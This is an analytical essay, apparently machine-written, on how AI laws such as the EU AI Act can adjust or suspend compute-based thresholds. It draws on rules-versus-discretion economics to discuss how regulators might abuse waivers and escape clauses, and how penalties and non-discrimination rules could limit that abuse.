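# Adaptation triggers and escape clauses in AI regulation, and how to keep them from being abused

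## What these clauses are and why AI laws need them

Adaptation triggers and escape clauses are provisions that let a law change, or stop applying for a while, when it no longer fits the circumstances. Trade, banking and emergency law have long had such provisions. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence need them because the main ones so far use a fixed number to determine which AI models they cover, and what a regulator can infer from that number changes from year to year.

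The number is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and add a revenue test of $500 million for large developers (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

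EU negotiators agreed on their text in December 2023. GPT-4, released that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the research group Epoch AI. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Flash. DeepSeek-AI's technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's size as 13 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) and its training data as 32 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times parameters times tokens, which here is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a quarter of the European threshold, a fortieth of the American one and roughly an eighth of GPT-4's figure. Yet DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, performs comparably on reasoning tasks to GPT-5.2, a model several generations newer than GPT-4.

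One weakness of this case is that DeepSeek made the comparison itself, and only for reasoning. It concedes that V4-Flash knows less than the larger V4-Pro and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, gave V4-Flash 47 points on its general index, well below V4-Pro. Another weakness is that the estimate covers only the first and largest phase of training, while the EU counts the cumulative total. To reach 10^25 FLOP, V4-Flash would need three times as much computation in later phases as in the first. V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 by the same arithmetic, would need only another 3 percent. V4-Flash may therefore be harmless, but it is still good evidence that 10^25 FLOP no longer separates the models it separated in 2023.

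### The terms

A *threshold* is the level above which a rule's duties apply, such as 10^25 FLOP. An *adaptation trigger* is a condition, written in advance, that changes a threshold or duty when met, or starts the procedure for changing it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act contains a vague trigger, which requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure to which the European Parliament or the member states' Council may object. A more precise trigger might require the Commission to propose a new threshold within sixty days of an independent finding that a model below the current threshold performs as well as the typical model above it. That finding would rest on a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do, run under a stated procedure.

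An *escape clause* lets someone suspend or depart from a rule in stated circumstances, after which the rule applies again. An AI law could, for example, let a government lift a pre-release testing duty for a month so that hospitals under cyberattack can use a new defensive model immediately. A *waiver* exempts a named firm or group from a rule that still binds everyone else. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a waiver from antitrust law so that competing laboratories could coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

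An *emergency order* is a binding instruction, effective at once, to stop or restrict a particular model or activity. The US government issued one on 12 June 2026, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did this because it could not check nationality in real time, and the controls ended on 30 June. On 26 June, the government had approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, which was in effect a waiver.

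A *sunset* is a date on which a measure lapses unless somebody renews it. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act, contains something close to one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a grace period for providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. These providers have until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content in machine-readable form, and the grace period then ends automatically.

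The *decision-maker* is whoever can invoke one of these clauses, which may be a regulator, a government or a company. *Tightening* means adding or extending duties, and *loosening* means removing, delaying or narrowing them.

### Two ways a threshold goes wrong

Dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the requirement shrinks by a factor r every year, a capability that now takes k times the threshold drops below it after ln k / ln r years. A capability that now takes ten times the threshold would drop below it in a little over two years at the slow estimate and in less than seven months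 at the fast one. This range is too wide for a legislator to sensibly schedule fixed annual cuts to the threshold in advance, which makes it more attractive to tie the change to an observed event.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A model that reasons at length before it answers, or drafts many answers and keeps the best, does better than its training compute would suggest. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that relies on repeated sampling and longer reasoning. V4-Flash fits this pattern, since it comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning only with a larger "thinking budget". None of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* imposes duties based on computation at the time of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds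 distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on what a large one produces, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. California counts fine-tuning towards its 10^26 threshold, but an extra 1 percent will seldom push a model over it.

All of this calls for tightening. Lawmakers can lower the number, or bring capable small models in by some other criterion.

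A threshold can also have the opposite problem and cover models that have become ordinary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted this before the AI Act was in force. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he argued that the European threshold would cover far more firms than regulators expected, because very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

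The American threshold is on the same path, but later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is uncertain (its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80), but the count climbs steeply in every scenario. A regulator with a fixed staff then has to spread its attention over dozens of unremarkable models, and their developers pay to comply with duties that lawmakers meant for others. The remedy in this case is to loosen the rule, most simply by raising the threshold.

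Both errors are present at once in Europe. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in 2025 that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold already, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He was speaking of an earlier DeepSeek model, more than a year before V4. A single threshold cannot fix both problems, because any change that eases one makes the other worse. If the EU lowered its threshold to 2 × 10^24 to cover V4-Flash, it would also cover Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 72B, two Chinese models from 2024 that Epoch AI puts at 3.0 and 7.9 × 10^24 and that are nowhere near the frontier today. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, it would cover only two of the models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's 2025 list, and V4-Pro would be a factor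 of ten below the threshold.

Raising and lowering the threshold also have different supporters. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. A higher threshold may still be right, but a provision for changing the number needs to deal with each direction separately, because the people who gain from loosening the rule are usually the ones it binds.

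### Legislative time

Parliaments can always correct a bad threshold by passing another law, so the case for writing triggers in advance depends on how quickly they can do that compared with how quickly the technology changes.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect in phases, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* lays out. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

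By contrast, DeepSeek's own estimate in 2026 was that V4-Pro, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by three to six months. The slow estimate, a threefold efficiency gain each year, compounds to a factor of about 19 over the 32 months between the political deal and the Commission's first power to fine. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of that period would take around 5 × 10^23 by the end. The fast estimate compounds to more than 50,000, which is mostly a reason to distrust it over such a long period. Meanwhile, the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year on Epoch's 2025 figures, and would have become almost sixty times bigger over the same 32 months if that trend had held, so both errors were getting worse at the same time.

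A power to adapt can also go unused. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on a new threshold that it could adopt without reopening the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by 9 April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite urging from experts and governments.

### How the AI Act adapted without a trigger

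The AI Act once adapted quite well to a technological surprise. Uuk (2026) gives a participant's account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied for the change.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. It had no obvious place for a single model that could support thousands of uses, a gap that the institute and others pointed out in the public consultation of August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. By late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, the member states had agreed that providers of such systems should have some obligations. Parliament went further in June 2023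 with a tiered regime for foundation models. The December deal merged the two positions into basic duties for all general-purpose models, lighter ones for open-source releases and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

Uuk cites this history against critics who say ChatGPT caught Brussels by surprise, and he is right about the chronology. But the history is less comforting as a model for the future. The negotiators could add a chapter on general-purpose models because they were still working on a draft. Had ChatGPT arrived two years later, the gap would have been in a law already in force, and closing it would have required a new proposal and a new negotiation. No one was obliged to act, either. Outsiders had described the gap in August 2021, yet it stayed open for 28 months and became "politically impossible to ignore", in Uuk's words, only after ChatGPT became a worldwide sensation.

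A trigger is meant to replace that kind of luck, but it is hard to word because surprises do not fit conditions written in advance. A clause that lowered the EU threshold whenever a small model passed a named reasoning test would be hard to abuse, but useless if the next jump in capability came in hacking or biology. Drafters therefore use broad terms such as "when necessary". That wording lets the Commission lower the threshold because small models have become capable, or raise it because ordinary models have crossed it. The Commission might also raise it because influential governments want relief for national companies, and cite the number of ordinary models above it as the reason. From outside, the two increases would look the same. Wording broad enough to cover surprises therefore also allows *discretionary abuse*, which is the use of a clause for a purpose it was not given for, especially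 one that benefits the decision-maker or those it favours.

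## How much discretion to leave, and how it is abused

The surest protection against abuse of discretion is a rule that nobody may change or suspend. Economists long struggled to explain why a well-meaning government would want one. Fischer (1988) explains that, in monetary policy, a central bank with full discretion could adopt any desirable policy, so binding it to a rule seemed to have no benefit.

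Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the flaw in this reasoning. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people were sure that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Each government decision is right at the time, but the result is worse than if the government had banned building at the start.

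People act today on what they expect policy to be tomorrow. A government that waits until tomorrow to choose takes today's actions as given and ignores how its predictable choice influenced them. Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation. In their model, unemployment equals u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is the natural rate of unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. But people know it is tempted to do this and adjust their expectations, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment stays at u*.

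This problem can arise even when nobody is corrupt or badly informed. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that it arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. The harm may also be large. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, calculates a large welfare loss when a central bank cannot commit itself, compared with one that holds to an inflation target.

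The same thing could happen under an AI law. Suppose a regulator may waive a pre-release safety test when delay would cause serious harm. A developer could then neglect to prepare for the test and sign up hospitals in advance, so that delay really would cause serious harm. An honest regulator would grant the waiver, and other developers would see that the tactic works.

### A rule with a costly exit

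A rule that nobody can change also stays in place when it is badly wrong, which is a serious drawback for something like a compute threshold. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered policymakers with limited knowledge of the economy's structure and of the probabilities of shocks. Such policymakers cannot write a good response to every shock in advance, and waiting until they have learned one is harmful. Flood and Isard concluded that combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with some discretion was attractive in these conditions. AI regulators are in much the same position, since they cannot list the capabilities of the next models.

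It is hard to allow discretion without making the rule ineffective. Lohmann (1992) suggested a way in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the option of dismissing the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed. The larger the penalty, the more extreme the shock must be before the banker departs from the rule.

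Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, worked out a similar idea for trade agreements, most of which let a country suspend its concessions for a time. In their model, a government compares this year's gain from protecting a domestic industry with the penalty for using the escape clause. If the gain is smaller than the penalty, the government keeps to the agreement. If the gain is larger and the penalty is bearable, it protects the industry, accepts the penalty, and returns to the agreement afterwards. If the gain is large but the penalty is so high that leaving is more attractive than accepting it, the government leaves for good. Countries therefore use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low and abandon the agreement if it is too high. An AI law with no usable escape clause runs a comparable risk, because a parliament under enough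 pressure can repeal it.

Decision-makers will also look for the exit that costs them least. Trade law has several exits, and Rosendorff and Milner report that countries had used the antidumping clause, which generally costs less than the formal escape clause, more than two thousand times since 1970. An AI regulator that had to pay for a formal suspension might quietly stop enforcing the duty instead.

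The trade model differs from AI regulation in two ways. In trade, no one has to enforce the penalty, because a country accepts it voluntarily to keep its partners' cooperation. A national AI regulator has no such partners, so the law has to specify who enforces the penalty against it. Trade negotiators also accept political pressure from domestic firms as a legitimate reason to use the clause, since giving way temporarily preserves the agreement. In a law meant to protect the public from dangerous models, giving way to that pressure would usually be an abuse of the clause.

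### What firms expect

Even a well-chosen penalty for using an escape clause does not guarantee that decision-makers will use it only in emergencies. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied a government that has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate and faces a political penalty if it devalues. Workers settle their wages before they know whether it will. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. Those wages lead to job losses if the government then holds the rate, and the more jobs are at stake, the more willing it is to accept the penalty and devalue. Expecting a devaluation therefore makes one more likely. If workers expect the rate to hold, wages stay moderate and the government has less reason to devalue.

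The same clause, with the same penalty for using it, can therefore work well or very badly. One of Obstfeld's numerical examples has three possible outcomes. He measures society's loss by how much more volatile economic shocks would have to be to do equal damage under perfect commitment, so a loss of 1 means they would have to be twice as volatile. In the best outcome, the government has about a 13 percent chance of devaluing in any period, and the loss is 0.87, slightly better than the loss of 1 under a permanently fixed rate. In the worst, it devalues in almost every period and the loss is 3.29, nearly as bad as the 3.36 it would suffer with no rule at all. Bad outcomes can thus occur even when the penalty for devaluing is set correctly, though Obstfeld chose the parameters rather than estimating them, and in another example, with a weaker temptation to devalue and a stricter government,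 only the good outcome is possible.

Whether developers prepare for a testing duty for AI models could likewise depend on whether they expect the regulator to enforce it. If they do, they hire testers and book outside evaluators, and few need relief when the deadline comes. If they expect a suspension, they save the money, and the regulator must either suspend the duty or keep useful products off the market. Charging the regulator for a suspension may not be enough to prevent this. The law could also deny relief to any firm that had time to prepare and did not.

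Expectations also affect investment. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) models a firm that decides whether to enter a new market before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. The policymaker can set the level of regulation in advance, or leave it to an agency with the same aims that will decide once the harm is known. The agency can always fit the regulation to the actual harm, so the only reason to prefer a rule in the model is that it may attract more investment.

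The effect of discretion on investment depends on what the firm is unsure about. A firm that knows it will be regulated, but not how strictly, expects higher profits under discretion, so the policymaker has no reason to bind the agency. But a firm that doesn't know whether it will be regulated at all may expect higher profits under a rule. An agency that finds serious harm will regulate heavily, while one that finds very little can at most leave the firm unregulated. A rule written in advance is a compromise between these cases and can be lenient enough to persuade the firm to invest. Montagnes and Wolton give the example of fracking, which boomed in Texas and North Dakota after these states promised no rules beyond the federal ones, but grew only moderately in Ohio and Pennsylvania, which waited for evidence. They claim only that the legal framework was probably one of many factors.

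A developer just below a compute threshold, as DeepSeek probably is with V4-Pro, does not know whether the extra duties will apply to it, while a developer far above the threshold is unsure only about the details. This supports fixing in advance when the threshold may move, and giving regulators more freedom over what the duties require. But the rule in this model attracts investment partly by regulating too lightly when the harm turns out to be serious, and the proof that it is better holds only if the worst possible harm is not too large. Lawmakers who worry about catastrophic misuse cannot assume that. The model also relies on particular assumptions about how regulation affects costs and profits.

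Montagnes and Wolton also find that some bias in an agency can be useful. When a firm is unsure whether it will be regulated, a policymaker can often do better by giving discretion to a moderately pro-business agency than by setting a rule, as long as the policymaker can credibly promise not to replace the agency once the firm has invested.

### A worked example of bias and cost

A small illustrative model, not based on data, shows how a decision-maker's bias interacts with the burden of departing from a rule. Let s be the change in a threshold that would be best for society, and let the existing rule fix the change at 0. The decision-maker would prefer a change of s + b, where b > 0 is its private bias. Society's loss is the squared distance between the actual change and s. The decision-maker's loss is the squared distance between the actual change and s + b, plus a burden c if it departs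 from the rule.

We can count changes to the threshold in factors of ten from the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so a change of 1 raises it to 10^26 and a change of −1 lowers it to 10^24. A decision-maker with b = 1 always wants a threshold ten times higher than the best one, perhaps to spare its country's developers from regulation.

If the decision-maker keeps to the rule, society loses s². If it departs, it chooses s + b, and society loses b². Society gains from a departure only when |s| > b, but the decision-maker departs whenever (s + b)² > c. With c = 0, it departs in every case except s = −b, where the rule is already what it wants.

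Now set c at 4b². The decision-maker departs only if s + b is above 2b or below −2b, that is, when s is above b or below −3b. This is exactly what society wants for upward changes, but c is too high for downward ones. When s lies between −3b and −b, society would gain from a lower threshold, but the decision-maker's own gain from lowering it is less than c. The solution is to set c at 4b² for departures in the direction of the bias and at zero for departures against it. The decision-maker then raises the threshold only when s is above b and lowers it whenever s is below −b, so both errors disappear.

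With b = 1, three cases come out as follows:

| Best change (s) | Change if the decision-maker departs | Society's loss under the rule | Society's loss after a departure | No cost | Cost of 4 in both directions | Cost of 4 for increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Departs (wrong) | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Departs | Departs | Departs |
| −2 | −1 | 4 | 1 | Departs | Keeps the rule (wrong) | Departs |

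In the first case, the threshold should rise to about 3 × 10^25, but an unrestrained decision-maker would raise it to about 3 × 10^26, which is worse than leaving it alone. In the last case, the threshold should fall to 10^23 because small models are efficient. The decision-maker would lower it to 10^24 if changing it had no cost, but leaves it at 10^25 when the cost is 4.

The charge affects whether the decision-maker departs but not how far, so every departure still overshoots by b. An alternative is to limit the size of the change. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe found in a model of monetary policy that a simple cap on inflation could achieve the best attainable result, and that the right amount of discretion falls to zero as the temptation to inflate grows. In the example above, a cap at 10^26 with no charge produces the same losses for society as the one-sided charge in all three cases. But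 if no change is needed (s = 0), the decision-maker still goes up to the cap, and if a very large increase is needed (s = 4), the cap blocks it and society loses 9 instead of 1.

The model's most important omission is that lawmakers do not know the bias, b. If they set the cost at 4 because they think the bias is 1, and it is really 2, the decision-maker will raise the threshold whenever s is above 0, although society gains only when s is above 2. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) study trade agreements between governments that hide how much political pressure they are under. In Halac and Yared's *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, the hidden pressure also changes over time, and an extreme burst can push a central bank into a spell of high inflation.

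The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows s, that firms do not change their behaviour in anticipation, and that a threshold set too high does as much damage as one set too low by the same amount. None of these is safe to assume for advanced AI. The model leaves the cost c out of society's loss, so the decision-maker has to bear it personally or politically. Obstfeld makes the same point about devaluation, giving the example of a pay cut that goes back to the government's budget. He also sets separate costs for raising and lowering the currency.

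### How decision-makers gain from exceptions

The bias in the model represents several motives, the most familiar of which is the wish to favour a firm. Rosendorff and Milner assume that governments care about firms' profits because firms give them contributions and political support. Exempting a firm from an expensive duty is an easy way for a government to return the favour.

Officials can also use an exception as leverage. *Government by Waiver* (Epstein 2011) gives examples from several areas of American law. A city may waive its requirement for low-rent apartments if the developer agrees to pay for a school or a train station. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters under a vague "public interest" standard, could overlook a station's shortcomings in return for some control over its programming. A government that can waive AI duties could similarly excuse a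 company in return for some control over what its chatbot tells users about the government.

The state may also be a customer. A ministry that wants to use a new model at the border or in the army benefits from getting it quickly, and the regulator who decides whether to waive the safety tests may answer to the same cabinet. Abuse of this kind is harder to detect than a favour to a donor, because the officials involved may gain nothing personally and sincerely believe that the public benefits.

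Governments also want to protect national firms, as the French and German campaign for a higher EU threshold suggests. They can do this without naming a company. If a country's main developer trains its models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its foreign rivals train theirs at 2 × 10^26, raising the threshold to 10^26 for everyone exempts the domestic developer but not its rivals.

The desire to avoid blame has less predictable effects. Milton Friedman suspected that Federal Reserve officials cared most about prestige and avoiding accountability. A regulator that expects blame for an accident has a reason to stop a harmless model, and one that expects blame for delaying a medical breakthrough has a reason to approve a risky model. If both kinds of blame are possible, the regulator's safest course is often to do nothing, so that people criticize the outdated rule instead.

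Discretion is easiest to abuse when companies write their own safety rules. A developer that has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready also decides whether they are ready, and it earns revenue if it says yes. Making an exception would mainly harm its reputation, and it may avoid even that if outsiders never learn of the decision.

Most of these motives favour loosening rules, which is a reason to put a burden on loosening them and leave officials free to tighten them. An emergency order is different, because the official who issues it may want to punish a company that has fallen out of favour or help one of its competitors. The bias is then towards tightening, so the burden should be on issuing or prolonging the order.

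### Abuse, error and justified use

A decision-maker can benefit from an exception without abusing it. In the second case in the table, the threshold needs to rise a hundredfold, so raising it is justified even though the decision-maker also has private reasons to do so and raises it too far. An honest, unbiased regulator can still make a harmful exception by relying on a capability evaluation that later turns out to be flawed. A third regulator might use the same evaluation as a pretext, and the document it signed would look much like the other two.

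Abuse of discretion differs from legitimate use in its purpose, which reviewers can only infer. They can infer it better if they know what evidence the decision-maker had at the time, whether it turned down other firms in the same position, whether anyone involved stood to gain, and whether the exception outlasted the reason for it. A bad result is weak evidence of abuse, since honest regulators working under uncertainty will produce some too.

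American company law has a workable way to separate honest mistakes from abuse. Under the business-judgment rule, courts give executives the benefit of the doubt for decisions made in good faith, but leave them liable for self-dealing and bad faith. Epstein thinks this strikes the right balance, because nobody sensible would take a responsible job if courts routinely punished honest mistakes. The same reasoning applies to AI regulators. If the law treated every mistaken exception as an abuse, honest officials would avoid using an escape clause even when they should, and those most willing to use it would be those with the most to gain.

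### Government by waiver

Epstein himself is much more critical of exceptions than this suggests. He argues that people notice and resist government coercion but are slow to see the danger in government dispensations, because the firms that depend on the government's goodwill stop opposing it. Courts offer little protection. A judge can overturn a regulator's decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and the regulator can usually find enough peculiarities in a case to justify treating it differently. Lawsuits are also slow, and firms fear retaliation. A drug company with several applications before the Food and Drug Administration will hesitate to sue over one of them. AI developers that bring new models to the same regulator every few months would worry about the same thing.

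Epstein's main example is the health-care law that Congress passed in 2010. "Mini-med" plans, which give part-time workers very basic coverage, could not meet all of its new requirements, so the health department considered waivers case by case. By early March 2011 it had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organizations whose plans covered more than two million people. Epstein asks what happened to employers without the money or connections to apply. This is a fair question, but the number of waivers is not evidence that the department chose among applicants for political reasons, and the recipients included both large companies and trade unions.

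He accepts that waivers are sometimes necessary, and that a large and complicated society will always have hard cases. He would prefer a smaller state, which is little help to a legislature that has already decided to regulate AI. Two of the legal principles he discusses are more practical. The first is that any condition attached to a waiver should be relevant to it, so a regulator could ask an AI developer for better security before exempting its model, but not for a donation to a public research fund. The second is a non-discrimination rule, under which an authority waives a requirement for everyone in the same position or for nobody, so officials cannot deny a waiver to their opponents without also denying it to allies in the same position.

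Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith are more sympathetic to flexibility. In *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*, they argue that certainty and discretion are not opposites, because certainty is an aim of regulation and discretion is a tool for achieving its aims. Discretion can even increase certainty, since developers may find a regulator with published criteria for exceptions easier to predict than a rigid law that everyone expects to be set aside in the first emergency. Kalderimis and colleagues concede, however, that too much flexibility can weaken standards until the public loses confidence in them.

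Supporters of rules and supporters of discretion disagree less than they seem to. Lord Bingham, a British judge, argued that law rather than discretion should ordinarily settle questions of legal right, but he accepted discretion as long as constraints kept it from becoming arbitrary. Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, doubts that anyone can fully control how officials use their discretion, but she expects them to be consistent, proportionate and transparent. Epstein's non-discrimination rule is compatible with both views. In the health-care case, it would have led the department to exempt all mini-med plans at once, since they shared the same problem, and small employers would not have needed lawyers or connections. Likewise, if dozens of AI developers ask to be excused from a duty for the same reason, the regulator should change the threshold or the duty for all of them and save waivers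 for firms in unusual circumstances.

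## How AI laws now allow thresholds to be changed

If dozens of developers have the same good reason to be exempt from a duty, someone needs the legal power to change the threshold for all of them. In the European Union the Commission has that power, subject to a veto. In California only the legislature has it, and a state department advises it once a year. The US federal government has asked an intelligence official to set a classified threshold for a voluntary scheme. A bill in Congress would let a Commerce Department official raise a compute threshold but not lower it.

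### The Commission's duty to amend

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission itself judges when that is. The article sets no deadline and specifies no measurement that would determine whether a change is necessary.

It also doesn't specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. The article gives two examples of developments that might call for a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models can then reach 10^25 FLOP.

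The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) leans towards raising the threshold. It says updates should ensure that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models. On that reading, a small model matching last year's best would not justify lowering the threshold. But the document also says the Commission could introduce additional thresholds, and Article 51(3) lets it add benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could therefore combine a low compute threshold with a minimum test score, which would cover efficient models like V4-Flash without covering every old model of the same size.

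Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council, each of which then has three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. They can block the act but not rewrite it, and either can withdraw the Commission's power altogether. Three to six months is fast compared with the forty months between the proposal for the AI Act and its entry into force, but the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to adopt an act.

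### Adding and removing single models

The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can do this if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to cover. This partly addresses the problem that no single number can cover capable small models and leave out ordinary large ones.

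Annex XIII, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists the criteria. They start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute, and they include measures of reach, such as the number of users. The European Commission has said in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A small model that is good at carrying out long tasks on its own could therefore qualify. Under Article 52, the Commission may also update these criteria by delegated act.

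The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, these alerts are meant to tell the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, about models it may need to classify as posing systemic risk. They are the closest thing in the Act to an outside warning, since the panel does not have to defend the Commission's earlier choices. But an alert does not oblige the Commission to designate a model.

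A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess. Six months is a long wait when rivals may overtake the model in that time, but a shorter one would let a well-funded developer keep the AI Office busy with repeated requests.

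Providers above the threshold can also contest their classification. They have two weeks to notify the AI Office that a model meets the threshold, and according to Pinsent Masons, they may argue at that point that it "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The Commission's guidelines require them to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. It is sensible to put the burden on the provider, which has the best evidence and the most to gain. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should accept few of these arguments. If 10^25 FLOP becomes routine, however, many providers will be able to make the same argument, and under Epstein's non-discrimination rule it would then be better to raise the threshold than to judge each case separately.

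Designation could also be abused. It places extra duties on a named company, so a Commission that wanted to burden a foreign developer could designate its model and ignore a similar European one. The criteria are broad enough to make either decision look reasonable. A competitor that suspected this would need to know which models the Commission had considered but not designated, and the provisions on designation do not require the Commission to disclose them.

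### The dispute over raising the threshold

The Commission has faced pressure to use Article 51(3) since early 2025, when DeepSeek's success drew attention to the threshold. Commission spokesperson Regnier said then that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks of model capability should supplement it. Pinsent Masons pointed out that raising the threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would reflect developers' growing ability to get more capability from less compute.

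France and Germany wanted a higher threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported a revision and wanted a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted an easier way to do so. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law, and scheduled its briefing of the member states for 18 September 2025.

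Progress after that was slow. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's reading of the note. The note moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of "de-prioritised" items, though it was unclear whether this ruled them out for 2026. In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the threshold. It was still 10^25 FLOP in the version of Article 51 consolidated to 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

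It is hard to say whether this delay is a failure. The Commission may have concluded that a higher threshold would exempt dangerous models, or it may not have wanted to choose between governments that want relief and experts who worry about small models. Or it may have had too few staff, since the same people had to prepare for enforcement. These explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart because Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to publish a finding that a change is unnecessary. Requiring it to explain inaction once a year would fix this with little extra work.

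The order of the Commission's work also matters. France and Germany want the review of the threshold number, while the criteria for systemic risk could help the Commission deal with capable models below the threshold. If the Commission finishes the review and leaves the criteria for later, it may loosen the rule some time before it improves its ability to tighten it.

### California gives the power back to the legislature

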